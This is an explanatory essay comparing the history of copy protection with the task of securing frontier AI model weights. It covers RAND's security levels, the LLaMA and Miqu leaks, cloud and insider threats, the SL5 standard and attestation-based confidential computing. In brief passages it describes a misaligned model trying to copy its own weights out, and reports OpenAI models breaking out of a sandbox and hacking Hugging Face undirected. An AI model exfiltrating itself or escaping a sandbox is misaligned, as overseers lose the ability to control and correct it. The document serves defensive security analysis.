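# What the record of copy protection predicts about securing the weights of frontier AI models

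## What model weights are and what protecting them involves

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Whoever has them can run the model and alter it, so the companies that build frontier models (models at or near the highest capability of their time) usually try to keep them secret. Makers of software, films and games have worked for some fifty years on the related problem of letting customers use a work without letting them copy it. They often hid a secret inside a machine that the customer owned. People broke most of these schemes, though some lasted for years. How far that history applies to weights depends on where the weights are stored and who is trying to take them.

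A language model is a long series of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers called matrices. The model's architecture sets the order of the operations and the shape of the tables, and the weights are the numbers in the tables. The model converts text into numbers and uses the matrices to compute a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The weights start out close to random. Training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the predictions, and the finished weights are saved as a file. For frontier models this file runs to terabytes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from that report.

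The file costs far more to make than to use. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Many people inside a company have to know the architecture, and a thief might infer it from the weights themselves.

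A copy of a model's weights holds the same numbers as the original, so it computes the same answers. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability", whereas stolen training methods are of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply them. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft, as the trade outlet SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024.

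The owner also cannot take back a stolen copy. A company can change a stolen password so that the old one stops working, but a thief can keep running stolen weights on any suitable hardware without contacting anyone. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) added that a thief can strip out the safety training, and that the developer loses all say over who uses the model and for what. Such leaks have already happened. RAND cited press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024, and considered at least one a permanent leak of a model that was then at the frontier.

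### Where the weights sit

A model is trained on a cluster, a data centre hall full of accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do this arithmetic fastest. Each accelerator holds a share of the weights unencrypted in its memory, and the values change at every training step. The developer's engineers administer the cluster. Whoever runs the building controls physical access, and that may be the developer or a company that leases it the space and the machines. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in GPU memory, treats training as the sheltered stage because the parameters are transient and the infrastructure is tightly controlled.

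The cluster saves snapshots to storage during training, and the last snapshot is the finished model. Storage only has to keep the file, so the weights can stay encrypted there, and someone who steals a disk gets nothing useful without the key. The remaining risks are administrators who can reach both the file and the key, and extra copies. Researchers need the weights to fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrower task) or to study its inner workings. They may be tempted to make another copy each time, and a thief needs only one that is poorly protected. In May 2025 Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still kept on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

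To answer users, the developer loads the weights onto servers that run the finished model, a process called inference. Generating each token requires a pass through the weights, so they stay unencrypted in accelerator memory while the server is working. Users receive only the output tokens, never the weights. For this reason, *SpliTEE* (2026), a design for private inference, describes secrecy from users as "readily achieved" once the provider hosts the model remotely. It does not consider attempts to deduce the weights from large numbers of answers.

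Many of these servers are rented from cloud operators, who share control of them with the developer. The developer has administrator rights inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical computer with others. The cloud operator owns the physical computer, controls the software that creates the virtual machines, and employs the technicians who can open the cabinet. The weights are now unencrypted on hardware the developer does not own. According to *CloakLM*, neighbouring tenants, other accelerators on the same interconnect, and anyone able to observe the wiring between components might also gain access to them.

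Sometimes the developer sends the weights to a customer that runs the model independently on its own machines. RAND calls this on-premises deployment. The customer has the hardware and the administrator account, and the model must be decrypted in a building the developer may never enter. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) studies a defence for this situation and assumes that the device's owner can watch the GPU and everything in its memory.

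### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption at rest protects a stored file, and encryption in transit protects it on a network. Cloud customers typically have both, but the data are decrypted for processing, as Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026) explain in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft for the US standards institute NIST.

Protecting weights in storage and in transit is manageable because the key can be kept apart from the encrypted data. A stored file is useless to anyone without the key, which can be kept on a separate device. When the weights are sent over a network, only the sender and receiver need the key. But to run the model, an ordinary chip has to multiply the actual numbers, so the encrypted file, the key and the decrypted weights are all on one machine, and the decrypted weights stay there while the model runs. Someone who can read that machine's memory can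 get the weights without breaking the encryption.

The established way to protect small secrets is a hardware security module (HSM), a separate device that holds a key, uses it on request, never releases it, and responds to tampering. But a key is a few dozen bytes long, while a frontier model fills the memory of many accelerators that constantly exchange intermediate results. In 2024, RAND recommended developing HSM-like devices with an interface made for machine learning. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, describe a similar goal, in which data arrive encrypted, are decrypted only within the accelerator, and are encrypted again before the host computer can access them. This limits where readable weights exist, but the data are still unencrypted in the compute cores and the accelerator's memory, and the draft standard asks for tamper protection around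 both.

The commercial name for this approach is confidential computing, and it rests on three ideas.

The root of trust is the key or code, fixed in a chip, on which all the chip's later security checks depend. When the machine starts, the fixed code checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program then checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. For accelerators, Thiergart and colleagues ask for a root of trust with three functions: an identity set in hardware, protected storage for keys, and a way to attest. The weakness is that nothing checks the root itself. No software update can rewrite the fixed code if it has a flaw, and anyone who extracts the chip's identity key can impersonate the chip.

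A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor. On a normal machine, an administrator can read whatever is in memory. A TEE blocks such reads in hardware, isolating selected code and data from the rest of the system, including the operator's most privileged software. How well this works depends on the attacker. *SpliTEE* assumes that not even the service provider can eavesdrop on a TEE, and calls this a standard assumption. Bartock and colleagues make weaker claims, which they repeatedly limit to "normal operation" and to a patched platform that has passed attestation. They mostly consider attacks by privileged software, which is a narrower threat than an operator with physical access to the machine.

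Attestation lets a remote party check what software a machine is running. The TEE produces a report containing a platform identifier and measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the firmware, operating system and application as they were at the start. It signs the report with a key that is rooted in the hardware and certified by the chip's manufacturer. The remote party verifies the signature, compares the fingerprints with the values it expects, and releases the model's decryption key only if both checks pass. Attestation therefore depends on the signing key staying secret, but, as in copy protection, the key is inside a machine held by a party that may not be honest.

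### Four adversaries

The customer who owns the machine has time, privacy and a legitimate reason to run the model as often as it likes. It can also take the hardware apart, and if an experiment destroys a server, the customer loses only the price of that server. However, the customer usually has no access to the developer's own network.

A cloud operator also has the hardware, and far more of it, but it rents that hardware out under contract and has a reputation to lose. A technician acting alone, or an outsider who has taken over the operator's management software, is perhaps a more realistic threat than a company that decides to steal from its customers.

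Insiders at the developer may not need to defeat any encryption, because their work can give them access to the decrypted weights. RAND's example is a senior member of the research team, who has far fewer resources than a criminal syndicate but far better access. Thiergart and colleagues extend the category to AI models, treating a misaligned or compromised model that tries to copy its own weights out of the developer's systems as a distinct form of insider threat.

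A state can attack from outside, or it can act as any of the other three by buying a machine through a front company, breaking into a cloud operator, or recruiting an employee. RAND argues that recruitment is easier than people tend to think, because the recruiter doesn't have to reveal who they work for. The recruiter can appeal to transparency with an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, or to slowing AI down with one who thinks it is moving too fast. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, but a developer has a harder problem if its own government is willing to use its powers at home.

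### RAND's scale

RAND ranks attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, describes a system that should withstand attackers ranked at the same number, so an SL3 system should withstand OC3 attackers. The security levels are cumulative.

| Level | Attacker and resources for one operation | What the defence should achieve | Examples of measures added |
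|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1, amateurs: one person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Likely thwarts them | Access controls and access logs |
| SL2 | OC2, opportunistic professionals: one capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Likely thwarts most | Weights only on servers; managed encryption keys |
| SL3 | OC3, crime syndicates and insiders: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or one employee with significant access | Likely thwarts them | Few central copies; interfaces that resist copying |
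| SL4 | OC4, standard operations by leading cyber powers: 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | Likely thwarts most | Confidential computing; limits on output rate enforced in hardware |
| SL5 | OC5, top-priority operations by the strongest states: 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Could plausibly claim to thwart most | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

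The wording in the third column is deliberately weaker towards the bottom. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable, and the experts it consulted disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The scale also describes one operation at a time, while the leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year. If each attempt on a target succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 2 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance over fifty attempts would be about 64 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since defenders learn from the ones they catch, but a defence that stops most operations can still fail to protect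 the weights because a single successful theft is enough.

RAND puts insiders in the same row as crime syndicates because it judged the cost of defending against them to be comparable. The customer with a machine doesn't fit neatly into any row. Its budget might put it at OC1 or OC2, but it already has the hardware with the weights on it, which a far richer attacker would have to work to get. Copy protection dealt with that sort of opponent for decades, since people with little money had the disc and the player at home. Some designers would now deliberately have AI developers face the same sort of opponent. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes to license weights to a single device, with a TEE to stop the licensed copy from moving to another. Most frontier weights, though, sit in data centres, which a thief would first have to find a way into. Which of the four, the customer,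 the cloud operator, the insider or the state, resembles the adversary that copy protection faced?

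## The view that weights will leak as films, games and software did

Copy protection tried to stop customers from copying what was already on their machines, but most frontier weights never reach a customer's machine. Some people who lived through the copyright wars nevertheless expect weights to leak as films, games and software did. Alec Muffett, who blogs about security and encryption, is blunter than most. In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, he quotes RAND's statement that protecting frontier models will become more important as they grow more capable, and replies, "Um, no; they will become less important."

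### Muffett's three precedents

Muffett published the essay on 30 January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model that anyone could download. Muffett argues that people who are old enough have "been around this loop" before, with attempts to control the source code of the Unix operating system, the spread of cryptography, and the copying of music and films.

Muffett gives a full account only of Unix. AT&T owned it, but universities needed the source code for research, so AT&T and other vendors supplied it under strict legal terms that people largely ignored. Enthusiasts shared and hoarded copies. This lasted from about 1975 to 1995, when Linux, an open-source system, became a credible replacement. Most commercial versions of Unix then died out, though a few survived in niches such as network storage or inside products such as macOS.

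Vendors' secrecy about their source code helped to produce a free competitor. Anderson (2020), in *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of a security textbook, recalls that IBM stopped supplying source code in 1983 and that other vendors followed. Richard Stallman, an engineer at MIT who could not get the code for a printer driver, announced a project to write a free operating system, and Linux came out in 1991 under that project's licence. By then, leaked Unix code had circulated for years while the vendors went on selling, and the free substitute did them far more damage than the leaks.

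Source code still leaks by accident. According to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), a packaging error exposed 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. But source code is only loosely comparable to weights, since a competent team can write a program that does the same job.

Cryptography is an even weaker comparison. Governments tried to restrict encryption software, but a programmer could write it from a published description of the method. Rebuilding a frontier model's weights from a description requires paying for a training run. Copied films and music are a closer comparison, because they are also finished files that are expensive to make and cost almost nothing to copy. Muffett only links to Wikipedia for both histories, so the essay contains no general argument for why media files escaped control.

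### The darknet argument

Biddle, England and two fellow Microsoft engineers presented *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* in Washington on 18 November 2002. In the paper, "darknet" means all the ways people share digital works, from file-sharing networks to discs handed to friends. According to Ars Technica's *How four Microsoft engineers proved copy protection would fail* (2012), many people had expected the engineers' work to be the foundation of Microsoft's own copy protection.

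The argument starts from three assumptions, one of which is that some recipients of a widely distributed work will have it in a form they can copy. A player has to decrypt a film to show it, so the key must be somewhere in the customer's machine. EFF, an American digital-rights group, calls it "impossible" to hide something well in equipment that an adversary takes home. Most customers will never find the key, but a leak requires only a few who can. If, for illustration, one buyer in 100,000 had the skill, a film with a million buyers would have about ten who could do it. Biddle and colleagues also point out that a work can reach the darknet before anyone has applied copy protection to it.

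The other two assumptions are that users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them, and that fast connections link them to one another. If each person who receives an unprotected copy gives it to two others, about two million people would have one after twenty rounds. The protection on their players may still be intact, but they don't need to defeat it because the copy they receive is unprotected.

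This property is called break once, run anywhere. Doctorow (2004), in *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, told an audience at Microsoft that breaking the protection only required searching for the file that "someone smarter than me has extracted". A week after the engineers presented their paper, *DarkNet* (2002), a blog post from Princeton CITP, had already concluded that copy protection must be perfect, because one leaked copy can supply everybody. The post added that independent security experts had agreed on this for years, and that the paper attracted attention partly because Microsoft employees wrote it.

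Biddle and colleagues used a similar phrase, "break-once, break everywhere", in a slightly different sense, to describe a protection system in which the method that defeats one player works on every player of the same kind. A better system would make the attacker start again with each player, but it would not stop a popular film from spreading, because one defeated player still yields a copy that runs anywhere. Both problems apply to weights, because a stolen file works on any suitable hardware, and a flaw common to a family of chips could expose every model that relies on those chips.

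The argument depends on how well the people who copy are connected. If they share only within isolated groups, Biddle and colleagues say, even a system that fails everywhere at once can be "highly effective", because news of the break doesn't spread between them. Lawsuits had hurt file sharing in a related way by shutting down Napster's central index, which left users unable to find strangers' files. Biddle and colleagues expected friends and classmates to make up for much of this loss by sharing files on cheap discs and over fast connections. At the end of 2006, EFF judged that all three assumptions still held.

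"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" advised businesses to compete with the darknet on convenience and low cost, since a locked song is worth less to a buyer than an unlocked one. Muffett goes further and advises AI companies to give their work away and innovate faster than everyone else.

### LLaMA and Miqu

Two sets of weights have already leaked this way. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a group of language models for non-commercial research. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta would consider requests case by case from academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, a torrent of the model appeared on the message board 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). A torrent lets people download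 a file from one another without a central server.

Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also sent GitHub a takedown request, and the copy there went offline. By then 4chan users were already claiming to run LLaMA on their own machines.

The other leak involved Mistral, a French AI company. Around 28 January 2024, an account named "Miqu Dev" posted a model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day, as VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported. Users noticed that its prompt format was the same as Mistral's. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" in a post that Dataconomy reproduced. He said it was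 an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2 to start work quickly with a few selected customers.

The leaked copy was quantised, meaning its numbers had been rounded to save space. Even so, The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported early community tests in which it mostly equalled or beat Mistral's best open model, and one benchmark on which only GPT-4 did better. The copy also carried a watermark, which can help trace a leak but not prevent one. According to VentureBeat, Mensch did not ask for a takedown and commented on the page that the poster "might consider attribution".

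These cases suggest that the darknet argument can apply to distribution on a much smaller scale. Biddle and colleagues had in mind works sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users. Meta vetted its recipients and Mistral had only a few, yet both models leaked. However, the leaks are weak evidence that protection fails. Meta relied on an approval process and licence terms, and nothing technical prevented recipients from copying the files. Neither company behaved as though the loss was critical.

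### A file that nobody hands out

Biddle and colleagues excluded military, industrial and personal secrets from their argument because the owners do not usually distribute them widely. Frontier weights that stay on the developer's servers belong in that category. Users never receive the file, so the assumption about recipients, as stated, does not hold, and the developer does not have to defend the weights against the most skilled of a large number of people who each have a copy.

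Software companies made the same discovery. Anderson writes that hobbyists would always break protection on a customer's machine eventually, unless the vendor kept some critical code where they could not copy it. Vendors later moved much of their software online and sold subscriptions, after which "the issue of copy protection goes away". But this only prevents copying by customers. A work can still leak before it reaches any customer, and this is the main remaining risk for weights on the developer's own servers. The risk depends partly on how many places hold a copy.

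The assumption that people will want copies also holds for weights, although for fewer people. A darknet needs ordinary users to have devices that can play what they download. Any computer can play a film, but a frontier model needs far more hardware. Muffett would answer that the hardware barrier is falling, since people were running 671-billion-parameter models on $1,500 PCs for fun less than two years after the LLaMA leak. A state or a well-funded company could use a stolen model without waiting for hardware to get cheaper.

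Data centres also have fast internal connections, but the developer controls the link to the outside, which gives it a chance to notice or slow a large transfer. Film studios had no such control over their customers' broadband.

"Break once, run anywhere" applies even to weights that were never widely distributed, since any copy works as well as the original. A developer that keeps its weights in-house has fewer people to guard against, but a single successful theft is still permanent. A thief who posts the file publicly sets off the spread that the engineers described. A spy service would more likely keep its copy to itself, so the weights would reach only one rival, and lawsuits against file-sharing sites would do nothing to prevent that.

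A breach in autumn 2026 falls between a leak by a recipient and a theft from a developer's own servers. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for others, found on 6 October that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that on 24 October intruders reached its development machines through a cloud provider that criminals had attacked the day before. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news report, adds that the intruders accessed some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights. They got in through credentials and a supplier, as they might have at any company with confidential files. They did not have to defeat any copy protection, and Fireworks had not sold the weights to the public.

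If developers ship weights to customers' own machines, or license them to individual devices as some designers propose, the assumption about recipients would hold again. The darknet argument would then apply to weights almost as it did to DVDs.

### Whether protection fails or matters less

Most of Muffett's essay argues that thieves will gain little from stealing weights, though its title can be read as a prediction that they will succeed. Muffett lists RAND's recommendations, among them fewer copies, fewer people with access and programmes against insider threats, and calls them "great infosec policy", suitable perhaps for a corporate strategy document or a personnel database, but "utterly useless in the real world" for frontier weights. The essay comes no closer than this to predicting that the measures will fail, and it does not explain how a thief would get past them. A personnel database,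 like a set of weights, is a secret that its owner keeps on its own systems. If the measures can protect the database, the objection must be less about guarding a file than about whether guarding it preserves a company's lead.

The essay has held up fairly well on the lead. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported a widespread view that open models are three to six months behind closed ones. Muffett also saw openness as a "massive opportunity" for China, Japan and India. In October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that China had embraced open-weight models and that researchers thought this was narrowing its gap with the United States. Abilities can also spread without anyone stealing the weights. According to the OECD, Anthropic accused Chinese firms of using networks of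 accounts to extract capabilities from Claude.

The Unix comparison holds only up to this point. Linux caught up with its commercial rivals, most of which disappeared, but open models still trail closed ones. *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the lead of closed models at about six months and says it has stayed there for several years. A given set of weights therefore loses its advantage quickly, but the newest set always has one, and six months of progress may be worth more to a thief as models become more capable.

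Muffett is also answering a different question from RAND's. The essay is about how to compete, while RAND worries about misuse as well as theft. Perrigo reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models in internal tests broke out of their sandbox and hacked into Hugging Face without any employee directing them. A thief with those weights would have had that ability months before free models were expected to offer it. A free equivalent released later would not undo an attack made in the meantime, though it would limit how long secrecy could help.

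In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage uses the half-joking name "security doomers" for people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Brundage considers this position reasonable because attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once, and states can spend enormous sums. Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, reportedly cost around a billion dollars. These reasons apply however few people hold a copy, so the history of films and games adds little to them. Brundage still thinks that weights are worth trying to protect.

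## The view that a secret kept at home is unlike a copy that is sold

People who think that weights are defensible start from the fact that an AI developer can sell a model's answers without giving customers the model. The developer computes the answers on servers it controls and sends only the text. A vendor that relies on copy protection, such as a film studio selling discs, has to give every customer both the locked work and the key to it.

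The developer can also respond to an attack in ways that a vendor cannot. When someone breaks the protection on a disc, the vendor can improve the next product but cannot change the discs it has already sold. A developer that finds a flaw can replace the servers, remove an administrator's access or move the weights to another building. It can log every access to the file, and it decides how many copies exist. The attacker also has a harder task. The owner of a games console can experiment on it in private for years and publish partial results for other hobbyists to build on. Someone stealing weights from a data centre has to work inside the victim's network or building, where one failed attempt may expose the whole operation.

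Weights are also easier to guard than an AI company's other secrets, which is partly why RAND concentrated on them. The file is so large that the owner has a better chance of noticing someone copying it. Most people who work with a model only need to run it, so the developer can give them an interface that returns results without letting them read the file. But an engineer can memorize the architecture. Training methods are especially hard to confine because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, they are spread across source code, documents, conversations and people's expertise, and someone can learn some of them from a glance at a screen.

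### The arithmetic of exposure

If n sites hold the weights and each independently leaks with probability p in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for repeated attempts on one target.

If each site has a 1 percent chance of leaking the secret in a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, a developer with twenty sites has a risk of about 18 percent. With a secret hidden in a million consoles, a leak is practically certain. Even if each owner had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of extracting the secret, the chance that none of the million would manage it is about 1 in 22,000. A developer can reduce the number of places that hold the secret by closing a site, but a console maker can do so only by selling fewer consoles.

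The risk also grows over time. Over ten years at the same rate, it is about 10 percent for one site and about 87 percent for twenty.

Real sites often run the same software, so one flaw may open all of them and their risks are not independent. In the extreme case, where all twenty sites fail together or not at all, the yearly risk falls back to 1 percent because the attacker effectively faces a single target. But shared software also makes a flaw more valuable to an attacker, who can try it at every site and needs it to work at only one, so p may rise.

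Some sites are also less secure than others. If nineteen sites each have a yearly risk of 0.1 percent and a neglected twentieth has a risk of 5 percent, the total yearly risk is about 6.8 percent, most of it from the neglected site.

### RAND's recommendations

RAND identified 38 ways of attacking weights, in nine categories. They include software flaws, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, wiretaps, bribery, extortion, armed break-ins and military takeover. Attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real systems. Some are cheap, and RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Eight are probably beyond criminals and insiders but feasible for leading states, so a company that has prepared only for ordinary crime may have overlooked them. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, since good software security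 does not stop an employee from taking a bribe.

RAND (2024) made eight urgent recommendations, most of which it thought a company could carry out in about a year. Two reduce the number of targets by keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and authorising fewer people to access them. To make the remaining targets harder to attack, RAND advised companies to plan for the full range of attackers, harden the interfaces through which people and programs use the weights, run insider-threat programmes, build several layers of defence, and hire outside teams to attack them as real adversaries would. It also recommended confidential computing, which it considered harder to implement than the rest but which had strong industry support.

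Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them fell sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

RAND was least confident about securing models that customers reach over the internet. It called protecting them from the most capable attackers "currently not feasible" and thought the necessary measures might take five years to develop and deploy. Its benchmark for SL5 keeps weights on a completely isolated network "except for production use", which covers the copies that serve customers. The argument that a developer can serve a model without handing over the file holds for customers, but RAND's benchmark for stopping the strongest states depends on technology that did not yet exist in 2024.

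### Nevo's proposed sprint

Nevo, the RAND report's first author, has since proposed a government programme to close this gap. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues that AI companies will spend too little on security if left to themselves. A company bears only part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company loses no profit in peacetime. A company that invests heavily in security on its own may also fall behind rivals that don't.

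Nevo wants the United States to develop the tools for SL5 over two to three years without necessarily deploying them all at once, an approach Nevo calls "optionality". The government would have the tools ready if a model turned out to matter for national security, and developers would not have to slow down in the meantime. But somebody would still have to decide when to use the tools, and the commercial pressures Nevo describes would remain.

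The proposal covers software, hardware, personnel, facilities and joint operations. The joint operations include quarterly exercises in which the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using the methods of a hostile state. The facilities would be the largest undertaking. According to Nevo, no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a high-priority operation by a highly capable state. The government would first support small prototypes that could run models but not train them from scratch. These could also house a model whose importance became clear only after training. Full-scale data centres costing tens of billions of dollars would follow. The government would own these and run them through public-private partnerships, as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories.

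### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues have begun to turn the same idea into detailed requirements. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort begun in March 2025 that includes security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. The Task Force wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

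This timetable explains why the first draft concentrates on facilities, hardware and staffing. Work on these has to start now, while measures that a developer can put in place within six months can wait. Chip makers have to include security features before a design goes to the factory, so developers need to approach them while the architecture can still change. Builders have to plan the radio shielding and unbroken walls of a secure data centre from the start. A company also needs time to vet its staff and set up the organisation that will monitor them. The authors are unsure whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5 without the government's help.

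The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, an American catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use. It keeps the catalogue's wording and adds guidance for SL5. Version 0.1 dates from March 2026. The web edition, which Thiergart and colleagues updated on 4 June 2026, has 43 controls in ten families.

| Control family | Controls | Example of what SL5 adds |
|---|---|---|
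| System and communications protection | 11 | Two encryptors from different suppliers on every link between facilities |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Tamper protection for accelerators |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Security features written into contracts for chips |
| System and information integrity | 5 | Accelerators that run only signed code |
| Access control | 4 | Approval by two people for sensitive operations on weights |
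| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Entrances with two interlocking doors |
| Personnel security | 3 | Five levels of vetting, according to access |
| Configuration management | 1 | Only approved software near the weights |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | Accelerators that verify one another before exchanging data |
| Program management | 1 | Monitoring of staff that increases with their access |

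A complete standard would need many more controls, and the plan is to draw them from existing government baselines. Others have also recommended starting from NIST's catalogue. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, current data-centre standards rarely require enough protection against stray electromagnetic signals, except in classified settings.

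The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. It contains smaller areas called weight enclaves, which hold the most sensitive models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. Each enclave occupies a single facility. The developer must test and sign all code before it runs there, and nobody may program interactively. Hardware limits how much data can leave, so staff who need to move a large file to another enclave must carry it on encrypted physical media. The authors acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites.

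Nothing on the network is open to the public. This view mainly concerns a developer that is close to automating AI research, and whose best model is increasingly worth more inside the company than as a product. Such a developer would keep its secret at home in a much stricter sense than one whose model answers questions from the public.

Frontier model weights may need Security Level 5 (SL5) protection before it is ready. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the default path, SL5 will probably arrive after AI reaches the thresholds for automated AI research. It cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028, the year the paper's own target period begins.

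### Weights on other companies' machines

Developers often keep their unencrypted weights on servers rented from several cloud operators, so the secret's "home" includes buildings that belong to other companies. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, states that a developer's weights are no more secure than its compute providers.

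A commenter on *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* said that this threat fell outside the policy. The post's author disagreed, because the policy lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers it covers, and a cloud operator could have such a team. The dispute matters more for judging whether Anthropic has kept its word than for judging whether the weights are safe, since a technician at a cloud company can steal them even if the policy doesn't cover that threat.

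Defenders of the kept-at-home view have a better reply, which is that renting from several clouds might put a developer's weights at twenty sites instead of one, but not at a million. The developer can choose its hosts, set terms for them and leave if they do badly. A cloud operator also has far more to lose from a theft than an anonymous console owner. Still, each new host adds people and suppliers that a thief could attack.

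The reply is weakest on physical access, because a cloud operator has the machine in its possession, as console owners did. One participant in the debate over Anthropic thought it nearly impossible to protect decrypted weights from someone with unlimited access to the hardware. Another understood that the weights run inside a locked-down trusted execution environment, which receives keys only when it needs them, and asked what specific attack would defeat it. Renting adds little risk if that protection holds against the operator, but if it fails, p could be much higher at a rented site than at one the developer runs itself.

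### Whether a file in use can be safe from a state

Some security specialists doubt that any arrangement would be enough. In another forum discussion, one participant defined a "state-proof" system as one from which a top-priority Chinese operation would probably fail to steal the weights within two years, with "probably" meaning 80 to 90 percent. That is roughly SL5, and it is a fairly modest goal. If the risk is constant, the chance of theft is between 5 and 11 percent a year, and between 27 and 49 percent over six years of the same effort.

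A participant who had worked in formal security replied that nobody would achieve even this. This sceptic at first took "top priority" to mean one of the Chinese state's three most important goals, comparable to its own survival. The first participant explained that it meant one of the three most important cyberattacks of the year. The sceptic conceded a little but still thought it unreasonable to expect a file in use to survive two years of such an effort. The sceptic also believed RAND had left out many standard espionage techniques but did not name any, which makes the claim hard to assess.

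The sceptic also argued that companies would never adopt RAND's measures, such as isolation and the supply-chain rules, even though they might need them. In the sceptic's experience, clients who learned what a high level of assurance required often chose something far weaker and then treated it as equivalent. Thiergart and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that a developer gives up less by isolating its best model once that model is worth more inside the company than outside it. This does not help with a model that has paying customers, because it has to stay connected to the internet.

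## The view that hardware can hide weights from the machine's owner

Advocates of confidential computing argue that the right hardware can stop a server's owner from reading the weights that a developer decrypts on it. If so, a developer could run a frontier model on any cloud operator's servers, or in a bank's own data centre, with little increase in the number of people able to steal it.

In May 2024, hardware that could hide weights from the machine's owner was mostly a plan. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) pointed out that some valuable secrets, such as cryptocurrency keys, can be kept on devices that never connect to the internet, but weights are mostly useful online. OpenAI therefore called for GPUs that could prove their identity and receive encrypted weights. A developer could then encrypt a model for particular GPUs, and a thief who copied the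 file could not run it anywhere else. But OpenAI wrote that the technology was "still nascent". Similar features on CPUs had already had vulnerabilities, and OpenAI expected GPUs to have some too.

### Releasing the key only to an approved machine

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes step by step how attestation controls the release of the decryption key, as does Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), which Anthropic wrote with a security company. Details vary, but the steps are roughly these:

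1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores the file wherever it likes. It gives the decryption key to a key service, along with fingerprints of the software it has approved.
2. When the server starts, each program takes a fingerprint of the next one before running it, and the hardware stores the results. Engineers call this measured boot. A signature check stops unapproved software from running, whereas measured boot records whatever runs.
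3. The protected area generates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a report that contains the fingerprints and the temporary public key.
4. The key service, or a separate attestation service, checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the approved ones. It can pass a GPU's report to a checking service that NVIDIA runs.
5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the protected area has the private half, so an operator who intercepts the message cannot read it.
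6. The protected area decrypts the weights and starts the model.

Without the temporary key, an operator could show the key service a genuine report from an uncompromised machine and have the decryption key sent to a different machine.

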